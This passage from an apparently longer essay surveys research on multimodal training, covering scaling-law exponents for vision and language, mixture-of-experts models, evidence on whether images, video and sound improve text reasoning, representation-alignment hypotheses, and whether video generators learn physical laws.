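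Shukor and colleagues compared two designs. In late fusion, a separate vision network processes an image before the language model receives it. In early fusion, a single simple layer converts patches of the image into vectors, and one transformer does everything else. When both designs were trained from scratch with the same amount of computation, their losses were nearly equal. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, trained faster and needed fewer parameters. A developer can therefore give raw image patches to a single general network without increasing the loss, at least at this scale.

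The early-fusion models followed the standard formula with E = 1.904, α = 0.301 and β = 0.335. The best model size grew as C^0.526 and the best number of tokens as C^0.473, which is close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. The loss fell as C^-0.049, almost exactly the rate for GPT-3. At that rate, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The reduction was about 13% for captions and about 9% for plain text.

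The fitted curve also predicted the loss of models with 8 billion parameters, larger than any used to fit it, with an average error of about 0.6%. The exponents are less certain. When Shukor and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, the exponent for model size had a standard deviation of 0.09, so the experiments don't establish whether model size or data should grow faster. Changing the mixture of captions, documents and text also moved that exponent, from 0.52 to 0.58.

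### Why vision needs more data than language

Averaging results across modalities can hide a conflict between them. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures language and vision performance separately in models that both read and generate images. The models learn text in the usual way and learn images by removing noise that the training program adds to encoded pictures.

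Tong and colleagues used a method called IsoFLOP, after the standard abbreviation for floating-point operations. It works as follows:

1. Choose a budget of computation, such as 10^20 operations.
2. Train models of several sizes, giving each one exactly as many tokens as the budget allows.
3. Plot the loss on held-out data against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola. Its lowest point is the best size for that budget.
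4. Repeat for other budgets and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the best size and the budget. The slope is the exponent for model size.

For language, they found that the best model size grows as C^0.47 and the best amount of data as C^0.53, where C is the amount of computation used in training. For vision, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the computation, the best language model is about 3 times as large and is trained on 3.4 times as much data, while the best vision model is 2.3 times as large and is trained on 4.3 times as much.

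A single model has the same size for both modalities, but as it grows, the visual data it needs increases faster than the text it needs. If *N* grows as C^a and *D* as C^b, then *D* grows as N^(b/a). The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, for language and 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70, for vision. The ratio of visual data to text therefore grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13), or N^0.57. From 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, it rises by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14, and from 1 billion to 1 trillion by a factor of about 51.

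If a model with 1 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens each of text and visual data, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 48 trillion tokens of text and roughly 2,500 trillion tokens of images and video. A developer would have to train the larger model on less visual data than is optimal or use far more computation than is efficient for learning language.

The finding that the ratio rises with model size is more credible than the 51-fold figure, which is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the true exponents for vision were 0.40 and 0.60, the ratio would rise only about 13-fold at 1 trillion parameters. That would be an error of 0.03, well within the uncertainty that Shukor and colleagues found in their own exponents.

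The asymmetry also concerns image generation, a demanding task that requires a model to learn textures and lighting in detail. Most of this detail has little to do with science. A model meant to read microscope images may not need its image-generation loss to reach the optimum. The 51-fold requirement would matter most to the forecast if scientific reasoning improved only as quickly as image generation.

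### Mixture of experts

An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that every token passes through all its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters can therefore grow without increasing the computation per token. Scaling laws for these models usually count only the active parameters, those used to process a given token, as *N*.

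Tong and colleagues repeated their experiment with models that had sixteen times as many experts as they used for any one token. The exponents for language became 0.41 for model size and 0.59 for data, and those for vision became 0.36 and 0.64. The gap between the two model-size exponents halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same derivation, the relative need for visual data would rise about 10-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion active parameters, instead of 51-fold.

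The gap narrows almost entirely because language needs more data in a mixture-of-experts model. If compute grows a thousandfold, the optimal amount of text grows about 39-fold for a dense model and about 59-fold for a mixture-of-experts model. This makes it easier to train both modalities together, but it also uses up the supply of text faster as compute budgets grow. Shukor and colleagues saw the same shift in their mixture-of-experts models, with exponents of 0.36 for active parameters and 0.66 for tokens.

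The design also helps because the router can learn from the data how much of the network each modality should get, which nobody knows in advance. In a model that Tong and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens, far more experts came to specialise in text than in images, although the training procedure encouraged even use of the experts. Most experts in the early layers handled text, and the later layers had more experts for images or for both. Shukor and colleagues found that a learned router did better than a fixed rule that sent image tokens to one expert and text tokens to another.

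### What images and video cost in text performance

If training on images or video made a model worse at text, developers building a model for science would have good reason to leave that data out. Tong and colleagues compared a dense model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made it worse, probably because captions are written differently from other text.

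The models trained on mixtures all did somewhat worse than the text-only model on a separate collection of notes that differed more from the training text. The gap was small, but the mixture models had processed twice as many tokens to come that close.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, calculated how much total computation a model trained on both text and multimodal data needs to reach the same text loss as a model trained only on text. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens.

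| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra computation if the added tokens did nothing for text | Extra computation needed to match text-only loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16.9% |

In the middle column, the model keeps the same size and the same amount of text but also processes the multimodal tokens. The computation actually required was lower, because the multimodal data reduced the computation needed for text. At a ratio of 0.3, the saving on text was about 10%. Some of that saving may come from the words in the multimodal data rather than the pictures.

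The third step, raising the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, adds the most to the cost. It adds 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the first step and 5.1 for the second. The forecast is about training on nearly all public video, which could require many more visual tokens than text tokens, and we can infer little about that from a ratio of 0.3. The figures also assume that the developer can choose a new model size and amount of text for each mixture. Wu and colleagues don't claim that a model of fixed size, or one with a fixed supply of text, would recover its text loss, so their result is less reassuring for a developer who is running out of text.

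Developers can reduce the amount of multimodal data a model needs by teaching it language first. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal training with limited data. A model trained from scratch on captioned images needed more than ten times as much data to reach the same loss as one that started from a trained language model, and it described images less well. Captions are a poor source of language, so this comparison shows the value of good text more than any weakness in training on everything together. When Shukor and colleagues included text and documents in the mixture, their models caught up with one that had started from a language model. They needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to catch up on captions, but may have needed as many as 1 trillion for documents and plain text.

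Tian and colleagues also enlarged the vision part of the model separately from the language part. With a language model of fixed size, enlarging the vision network soon stopped helping, so it could not make up for a weak language model. The best size for the vision network grew steadily with the size of the language model, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

### How far the curves extend

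All of these models are small by the standards of leading developers. Tong and colleagues report their main comparisons at 10^21 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly 36,000 times as many. Shukor and colleagues predicted the results of an 8-billion-parameter model from models of up to 4 billion parameters, which is a much easier test than predicting across that gap.

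Two curves can fit results from small models equally well but give different predictions for larger ones. Shukor and colleagues fitted the best loss at each compute budget with a simple power law, about 29.6 × C^-0.049, which falls toward zero as compute C increases. Their full formula never predicts a loss below 1.904. The simple curve drops below that value at about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3. At least one of the two must therefore be wrong at the scale relevant to the forecast, and the experiments cannot determine which.

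Researchers also disagree about how to divide computation between model size and data. Wu and colleagues found that the best model size for language grows as C^0.65 and the amount of text as C^0.35. This is closer to Kaplan's advice than to Hoffmann's, and the reverse of what Tong's and Shukor's teams found for their own mixture-of-experts models. Wu and colleagues' method may explain part of the difference. They measured loss at points along each training run, with the learning rate held constant after warm-up, and used training loss instead of held-out loss.

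Such choices can greatly affect a fitted scaling law. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to text models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found that reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the curve's prediction error by 98%. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, since the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million. Most of the models in the multimodal experiments are larger still, so poor tuning probably had less effect there, but it could easily shift an exponent by a few hundredths.

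The data is also narrow. Shukor's, Tong's, Wu's and Tian's teams all left out sound, and only Tong's used video, at one frame a second. Tong's team also left out documents that mix text and pictures, as many textbooks and scientific papers do. The scaling premise is well supported for images and text up to about 10^22 operations, but there is much less evidence for sound and for long video with its soundtrack.

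### From loss to ability

A falling loss supports the forecast only if scientific ability improves with it. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.92 nats per token, or 2.77 bits. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.7 bits per character, which matches Gwern's estimate for human readers. Yet Chinchilla answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, well below expert performance. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and the human figure is uncertain, but it suggests that a model can predict ordinary text about as well as people do without reasoning as well as a specialist.

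Proofs are rare in ordinary text, so a model can lower its average loss just by getting slightly better at predicting news reports and product reviews.

Under some conditions, loss does track ability closely. Lourie and colleagues describe earlier work in which models with the same loss had the same abilities if they had been trained on the same data, even when they differed in size, settings and design. This supports using scaling laws when the data stays fixed. But the forecast depends on changing the data by adding images, sound and video. Two models with the same text loss may have quite different abilities if one was also trained on a million hours of video. The loss would not reveal this difference. It could favour the forecast, since Wu's team found that multimodal training improved some spatial reasoning in text.

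Some researchers predict test scores directly instead of predicting the loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training computation, provided the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. However, according to earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise found that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. Its method trains a neural network to predict scores from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. These forecasts work best when the model already gets some answers right, but on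 a test of original research it may get none right at first.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell steadily as models grew from about 60,000 to 200 million parameters and were trained on more data. On some chemical tasks, however, loss alone did not predict how well the models performed. These models are specialised and far smaller than foundation models, but in their case following the expected scaling law did not guarantee better performance on chemical tasks.

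*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict how 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, would rank on six hard reasoning tests. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and competitive programming. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation was 0.25.

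Patel and colleagues then gave each model worked solutions to the test problems and recorded how well it predicted them token by token, including how often its first choice matched the solution and how uncertain it was at each point. A combination of these measures ranked the models with an average correlation of 0.81 on tests not used to choose the combination. The best single measure averaged 0.54.

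Loss may still be useful during pretraining despite this result. The 18 models came from different families and had gone through different post-training, which can improve a model's mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages. Loss would be a better predictor of mathematical ability within one pretraining run. But the broad claim concerns models after post-training, and for those the weak correlation is a strong reason not to rely on general loss.

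How well a model predicts expert work is a better guide, and developers could use it to learn early whether training on video improves scientific reasoning. Patel and colleagues used solutions written by three strong AI models, and human experts could write the solutions for harder subjects. The method needs an existing solution for comparison, so it can't measure how a model would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

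## Whether images, sound and video improve reasoning

Training on images, sound and video can change a model in three ways. It can let the model accept new kinds of input, so a student can photograph a circuit diagram instead of describing it. It can improve perception, so the model reads the values on the diagram correctly. It can also improve reasoning about problems posed entirely in text, such as calculating a current from a written description of the circuit.

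How much each effect matters depends on the field. Pathologists recognise diseased tissue under a microscope, so better perception would directly help a model in pathology. Most mathematics is given to models as text, and text-only systems already do well at it, so multimodal training would help there mainly by improving reasoning. The transfer premise requires better reasoning, but many of the reported gains from multimodal training are in perception.

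### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

Tong and colleagues trained small models on combinations of text and image data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text improved image generation whatever the amount of image data. Adding images to a fixed amount of text barely affected text prediction, and the result was similar in their larger runs with 520 billion text tokens. They think text helps because image generators work from written prompts, so a model that understands the prompt better generates a better image.

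In the scaling experiments, training on both modalities improved text prediction for a dense model but worsened it for a mixture-of-experts model. The dense model's perplexity on web text (lower is better) was 13.3 when trained on both modalities and 13.6 when trained on text alone. For the mixture-of-experts model, the figures were 12.3 and 12.0, respectively.

Tong and colleagues found a clearer benefit in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual question-answering data, and others on 20 billion tokens of that data plus 80 billion tokens of plain text, captioned images or video. All the models trained on a mixture answered more accurately than the first.

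Plain text was among the additions that worked, so answering questions about pictures must depend partly on skill with language. The benefit from unlabelled video is more encouraging for the forecast, because video is plentiful and needs no captions. But every question in this test came with a picture, and Tong and colleagues used only perplexity to measure the effect on text, so their experiments don't show whether video helps a model solve written problems.

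Other researchers have also found that language improves vision. In *HoneyBee* (2025), a study of training data for models that reason about images, adding text-only reasoning examples improved problem-solving about images more than any other addition tested. Text that describes the visual world may be less useful. In one example from *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), a model whose pretraining text was 25% visual description answered a difficult question about an image correctly, while models with a larger share got it wrong. This is weak evidence, but it fits the view that descriptions can't fully replace images.

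### Scores on written problems

Wu and colleagues tested the effect on text directly by comparing models from their scaling experiments on 16 text benchmarks. Some of the models were trained on text alone, and others were also trained on 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. One benchmark, SpatialEval, includes written questions about mazes and maps. The scores below are percentages.

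| Active parameters | Average of 16 tests, text only | Average, with multimodal data | SpatialEval, text only | SpatialEval, with multimodal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 41.4 |

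The averages hardly differ, so the images didn't harm text ability overall and improved it little. Spatial reasoning improved at every size except the smallest. Wu and colleagues report that the spatial advantage widens as models grow, but these scores support that only loosely, since the gain is about 9 points at 590 million parameters, almost nothing at 874 million and more than 5 points at 3 billion.

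Scores also varied considerably during training. The largest text-only model scored 40.3% on SpatialEval after 225 billion tokens but 36.0% after 250 billion, so the final comparison uses a low score for that model. Averaged over the last three measurements, the 3-billion-parameter multimodal model still scores about 4 points higher than the text-only model of the same size. The spatial gain is probably real, but smaller than the difference in final scores.

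In mathematics, multimodal data had mixed effects on the largest models. It raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 48.8% to 52.4%, but the score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 26.7% to 26.3%. Because only the easier problems showed a gain, these results give little reason to expect that images will help a model find proofs. On BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, the score fell by about 4 points, but this may be due to chance, since it rose slightly in a model with 50 billion multimodal tokens.

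The multimodal models also used more computation, because they processed 30% more tokens. Wu and colleagues recorded scores throughout training, so the largest models can be compared after 250 billion tokens each. By then the multimodal model had trained on about 192 billion tokens of text and 58 billion of multimodal data. Its average score was 44.4%, against 44.8% for the text-only model. It was still ahead by 6 points on SpatialEval and 1.4 on GSM8K, but it was 2.8 points behind on MATH. This experiment therefore gives no reason to replace text with images to improve a model's mathematics on a fixed budget.

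It is also unclear whether the pictures caused the spatial gain. Wu's models learned to predict the words that accompanied images, not the images themselves, and those words often describe where things are. Training another model on the same captions and documents without the pictures would show whether the text alone produces the gain.

### Raw video, scanned pages and sound

*The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* claims that nobody has observed transfer from images to text reasoning, and that adding vision to a language model often makes its text reasoning worse. The second claim has good support. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to answer questions about images. Its score fell by 23.5 points on GSM8K and by 17.7 points on a set of 500 competition problems. The tuning data contained no text-only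 examples, and the model apparently lost some of its mathematical ability while learning to handle images.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether raw video could prepare a language model for this. They first trained another copy of the model on about 7 million YouTube clips, each with 16 frames taken five seconds apart. A vision network turned every frame into a grid of vectors, and the language model learned to predict each vector from the ones before it. The clips came to 64.4 billion visual tokens, with no captions or other text. They then gave this copy the same image tuning as the first copy.

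The copy trained on video scored 5.1 points higher on average across ten image tests and 2.9 points higher across four video tests. Its chart reading also improved, by 8.2 points. On 14 text tests it averaged 48.9%, compared with 48.0% for the other copy. But both copies were much worse at mathematics than the original language model. The copy trained on video lost 18.6 points on GSM8K and 16.5 on the competition problems, while the other lost 23.5 and 17.7. Training on video reduced the losses from the later tuning, perhaps because the model had already adapted to visual input.

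The gains on images and video also appeared within the first 30% of the video training (about 19 billion tokens) and then levelled off. If larger models behave the same way, the stock of public video would do much less to relieve a shortage of text than its size suggests. But a larger model, or one that processes more frames per second, might keep improving for longer.

The best evidence for transfer comes from images of scientific documents. Developers usually extract the text from a paper before training on it, which can garble equations and discard figures. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on images of the same pages, by continuing the pretraining of four existing models each way. In the visual version, the model learned to predict the features of each patch of a page from earlier patches. All the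 models then had identical fine-tuning and took text-only tests, including GPQA and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

| Starting model | GPQA: no extra pages | GPQA: extracted text | GPQA: page images | AIME: no extra pages | AIME: extracted text | AIME: page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
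| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 24.3 |

Page images did better than extracted text in all eight comparisons and on two other tests. They used about 20 billion visual tokens, while the extracted text used roughly 80 billion tokens. Every model gained 2 to 3 points on GPQA. The mathematics results are less consistent. Two of the four models gained less than a point on the AIME, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts, which reduces the effect of chance on individual answers, but 30 problems are still not a broad sample of mathematics.

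This is the kind of transfer the premise requires, because the models trained on images and improved on written problems. But the images were pages of scientific writing, full of equations, tables and labelled figures. The advantage was greatest where pages were dense with these features, and it disappeared for mostly plain text. Developers could therefore get more out of the papers and textbooks they already have, but the result gives no comparable reason to expect that everyday video, such as holiday footage, will make a model better at chemistry.

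None of the teams led by Tong, Wu, Hwang and Zhang trained on sound. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that a large model trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on either alone, but they measured how well the models predicted their data, not how well they solved written problems. A transcript is enough for most lectures, but heart murmurs and bird calls are identified by their sound, so training on audio should help a model recognise them. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* cites Google's Veo 3, which generates video with matching dialogue and sound effects, as a sign of how well video and sound fit together. A model could gain that ability without getting better at reasoning.

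### The argument from deafblind people

In the online discussion of DALL-E, some people argued that if deafblind people reason as well as anyone else, whatever makes human beings intelligent must work without sight and hearing. That would mean these experiments are testing for something intelligence doesn't require. Supporters of the argument add that evolution can't have prepared people specially for deafblindness, since hardly any of our ancestors were deafblind.

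Critics reply that deafblind people still have touch, smell, taste, balance and a sense of where their limbs are, through which they learn that objects are solid, keep their shape and fall when dropped. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, understood what a word was when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Evolution may also have predisposed human brains to think in terms of objects, causes and other minds, whereas a neural network begins with random parameters.

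The deafblind case shows that a person can reason without sight or hearing, but not that text is enough, because no one has ever learned from text alone. A model can be trained on far more text than any person could read, and this may make up for the missing senses. Evidence for that would have to come from language models rather than from deafblind people.

The critics' reply also raises a problem for the forecast. A person can push something and feel what happens, but a model trained on YouTube videos can't. Videos of other people acting are useful, but they don't let the model choose an action to test a guess. If deafblind people rely on touch and action, their example supports training robots more than training on public video.

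The opposite view is that text leaves out too much. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things. How much is lost depends on the subject. For example, a written description of a tumour leaves out far more than a written proof does.

A related argument is the classical grounding hypothesis, which holds that symbols cannot get their meaning only from other symbols. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a study of how models recognise a speaker's intentions, summarises this hypothesis and describes earlier experiments that bear on it. Tan and Bansal matched each word in a language model's training text with a related picture, and the model improved on text-only tests such as answering questions about a passage. Yang and colleagues got similar gains in commonsense reasoning from pictures that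 another model had generated from the text. Such pictures contain no new observation of the scene, although the image generator had presumably learned from real photographs. Visual information can therefore help with some language tasks, but the tasks in these experiments are far easier than research mathematics, and a model trained on a hundred times more text might have matched the gains without pictures.

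### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a more general reason to expect transfer, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality. If so, as models grow and improve, their internal representations should converge on the statistical structure of that reality, whatever kind of data they learned from.

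A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. Researchers can't directly compare the numbers from two networks, so they compare which inputs each network places close together. One common measure, which Huh and colleagues introduced for this purpose, works as follows:

1. Take *n* pictures with captions. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
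2. For each item *i*, find the *k* other items closest to it in the vision model. Call this set V_i.
3. Find the *k* closest items in the language model. Call this set T_i.
4. Calculate the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

A = (1/n) × Σ |V_i ∩ T_i| / k

If the models share three of every ten neighbours on average, *A* is 0.3. With 1,000 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

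If the hypothesis were true, images and video could replace missing text, because they would lead a model to the same representation. But text alone would also lead there, so images would speed up learning while adding little that text could not eventually provide.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports two problems with the evidence. First, agreement falls as researchers add more items while keeping *k* fixed. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a terrier picture may be the other dogs, and both models will find them. Among a million, the vision model may choose terriers in the same pose while the language model chooses captions with similar wording. The study did find strong agreement on broad classes and much weaker agreement within a class. Second, better language models no longer match vision models more closely once recent ones are included. More detailed captions helped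 only up to a point. The study concludes that the measure captures "translation between two differently organized maps".

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly defend the hypothesis. They found that newer, more capable language models still match vision models more closely than older, weaker ones do, provided the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models sometimes matched each other better than models that developers had deliberately aligned. But models of different modalities matched much less closely than models of the same modality. Both studies found shared structure and a substantial gap between modalities, and they differ mainly on whether better models are still narrowing that gap.

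Researchers who accept the shared structure don't all explain it as Huh and colleagues do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that linear transformations can map text, image, sound and brain data onto one another, but rejects the Platonic account as implausible metaphysics. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models agree because they all encode the attributes of objects, such as being red or having wheels, as directions in their representations. In their experiments, extracting these attributes often strengthened the agreement between images and text.

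Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agree more closely with one another about common words than about rare ones, which they attribute to scarce data. If the same is true between text and images, transfer would be weakest for specialist terms, where an expert model would need it most. Agreement about which things are alike is also only a start towards reasoning. Two models can both represent a violin as similar to a cello even if neither can calculate the frequency of a string.

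### The same problem in words and in pictures

If a model had a single understanding that served every modality, it should answer a question equally well whether the question is given in words or as a picture. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models. Earlier comparisons were often unfair because the picture and the text held different information, or because the picture was just a photograph of the text, so *SEAM* used four fields that have both a standard written notation and a standard visual one. A chess position, for example, can be a line of letters and digits or a drawing of the board, and each completely determines the other.

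The models often did worse with the picture, and their answers to the two versions of a problem agreed relatively rarely. Changing the pictures' appearance made little difference. The low agreement is stronger evidence against a shared understanding than the lower scores are. A model that reasoned the same way in both versions but sometimes misread the picture would score lower on pictures, but it would usually get the same problems right. Poor perception could still explain much of the disagreement if misreadings are common. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

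People and models also differ in how much they depend on words. In *Can you SPLICE it together?* (2025), people and models had to put shuffled clips from a video back in order. Human-written descriptions of the clips helped the models significantly but did not help the people, who could already see what was happening. The models reasoned better from a person's account of the clips than from the video itself.

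Developers can use this dependence on language to improve results. *HoneyBee* reports that the most effective change aimed at perception was training models to describe an image in words before solving the problem. That works well for a chess position, because a sentence or two can record everything that matters. With a photograph of a cell culture, the model has to identify what is important before it writes the description, and its later reasoning can't use any detail it leaves out.

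## Whether predicting video teaches a model how the world works

Training on images and video can raise a model's test scores without teaching it why things happen. The understanding premise holds that a model does learn this by learning to predict the data, and that it does so by forming a world model. Video is a natural test of this premise because the next frame depends on gravity, friction and collisions, whether or not anyone has described them.

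### A falling ball

Suppose a model trains on thousands of clips in which someone drops a ball from a height of one to two metres. It could learn the rule that all the clips obey. If y_t is the ball's height in frame *t*, Δt the time between frames and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then

y_(t+1) = y_t + (y_t − y_(t−1)) − g × Δt²

In video at 25 frames a second, a falling ball drops about 1.6 centimetres farther in each frame than in the one before. This holds for any height, and a ball thrown upwards rises less in each frame by the same amount until it starts to fall.

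The model could also learn to find the most similar training clip and copy it. On new clips of one- to two-metre drops, copying would predict almost as well as the rule, so the loss would be nearly the same for both. A 20-metre drop would reveal the difference. A real ball dropped from that height lands after about 2.0 seconds, moving at nearly 20 metres a second, but no ball in the training clips moved faster than 6.3 metres a second. If the ball in the model's prediction never exceeded that speed, it would land after 3.5 seconds.

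Learning to predict video well might force a model to learn the rule, because a model that copies needs a similar example for every height, throw and bounce. As the clips become more varied, it needs more examples, while the rule stays one line long. But training rewards a model only for the cases in its data, so once nearly every clip has a close match to copy, learning the rule reduces the loss very little.

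Causes are harder to learn than regular motion. A falling ball and its shadow meet when the ball lands, so a model could predict either one from the other. Someone who moves the lamp casting the shadow learns that the shadow depends on the ball, not the reverse. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main argument against learning physics by watching, since a model trained on video can't intervene. The paper also notes, on the other side, that language models learned grammar from prediction alone.

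### Tasks that nobody trained the model to do

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tested Veo 3, their employer's video generator, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, without any extra training, and analysed 18,384 generated videos. They made twelve attempts at each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 could show objects floating or sinking, air resistance slowing a fall, and light bending through glass. Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. This standard is generous, because a model that copies familiar scenes will sometimes be right.

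They measured performance on seven other tasks more systematically. In one, the model had to slide a red circle through a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. That is fast progress, but allowing ten attempts makes the task much easier. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 could reach 78% by succeeding on only about one in seven attempts.

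Some results suggest that Veo 3 relies on shortcuts. It separated objects from their background more accurately when asked for a green background (0.74, where 1 is perfect) than a white one (0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suspect this is because green screens are common in video. On visual analogies, where the model had to apply the same change to a second object, it handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations.

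A language model also rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so Veo probably contributed to those solutions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for physics. If the prompt mentions an apple falling, the video can't show whether the model represents gravity or merely follows the prompt.

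### Navigation from ordinary video

Tong and colleagues tested something closer to the definition of a world model, whether a model can predict the consequences of an action. They used recordings from robots' cameras and wrote each movement as ordinary text. The test works as follows:

1. Give the model four frames and a movement, and have it generate the view after that movement.
2. Sample 120 possible sequences of movements, each eight steps long, and have the model predict where each one leads.
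3. Search for the sequence whose predicted final view looks most like a picture of the goal.
4. Measure how far the planned path departs from the true one.

A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved moderately with another 50 billion tokens of the same kind, and improved more with 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead. Text and captioned images also helped, but less than video did. When the total was fixed at 200 billion tokens and the share of navigation data varied, performance levelled off at a share of 1%, or 2 billion tokens.

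This is encouraging for the forecast because most of what the model needed came from general data, which is far more plentiful than recordings from robots. But the model still needed some examples that linked movements to views, and most public video doesn't record the actions behind it in any usable form. Predicting the view after a left turn also mainly takes geometry. The robot doesn't push, heat or break anything, so the experiment is better evidence that models learn spatial layout than that they learn cause and effect.

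### Copying the nearest example

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the one with the falling ball. They wrote a simulator in which simple coloured shapes move at constant speed, collide or fly in a curve, so that every video obeys known laws exactly. They trained video generators of several sizes to continue a clip from its first frames, then measured the ball's speed in the generated video.

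Within the range of speeds in the training data, larger models trained on more videos made more accurate predictions. For constant motion, the error fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. The larger model's predictions were nearly perfect, since the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on true videos. At speeds outside that range, the models failed, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed this.

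The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes what the models did instead. One model was trained on fast balls moving in both directions. When it was given the first frames of a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and move left, apparently because the closest training clip showed a ball moving left. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square. In general, the models preserved colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because changing an object's colour alters more pixels than changing its shape.

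These failures are serious because a ball moving at constant speed obeys one of the simplest laws in physics. But the models did well when the missing cases lay between familiar ones. A model trained on collisions at low and high speeds, but not at a wide range of speeds in between, still predicted collisions at the missing speeds.

The model also got better at generating new combinations of familiar objects when it trained on more combinations. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically wrong when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, they judged 24% wrong.

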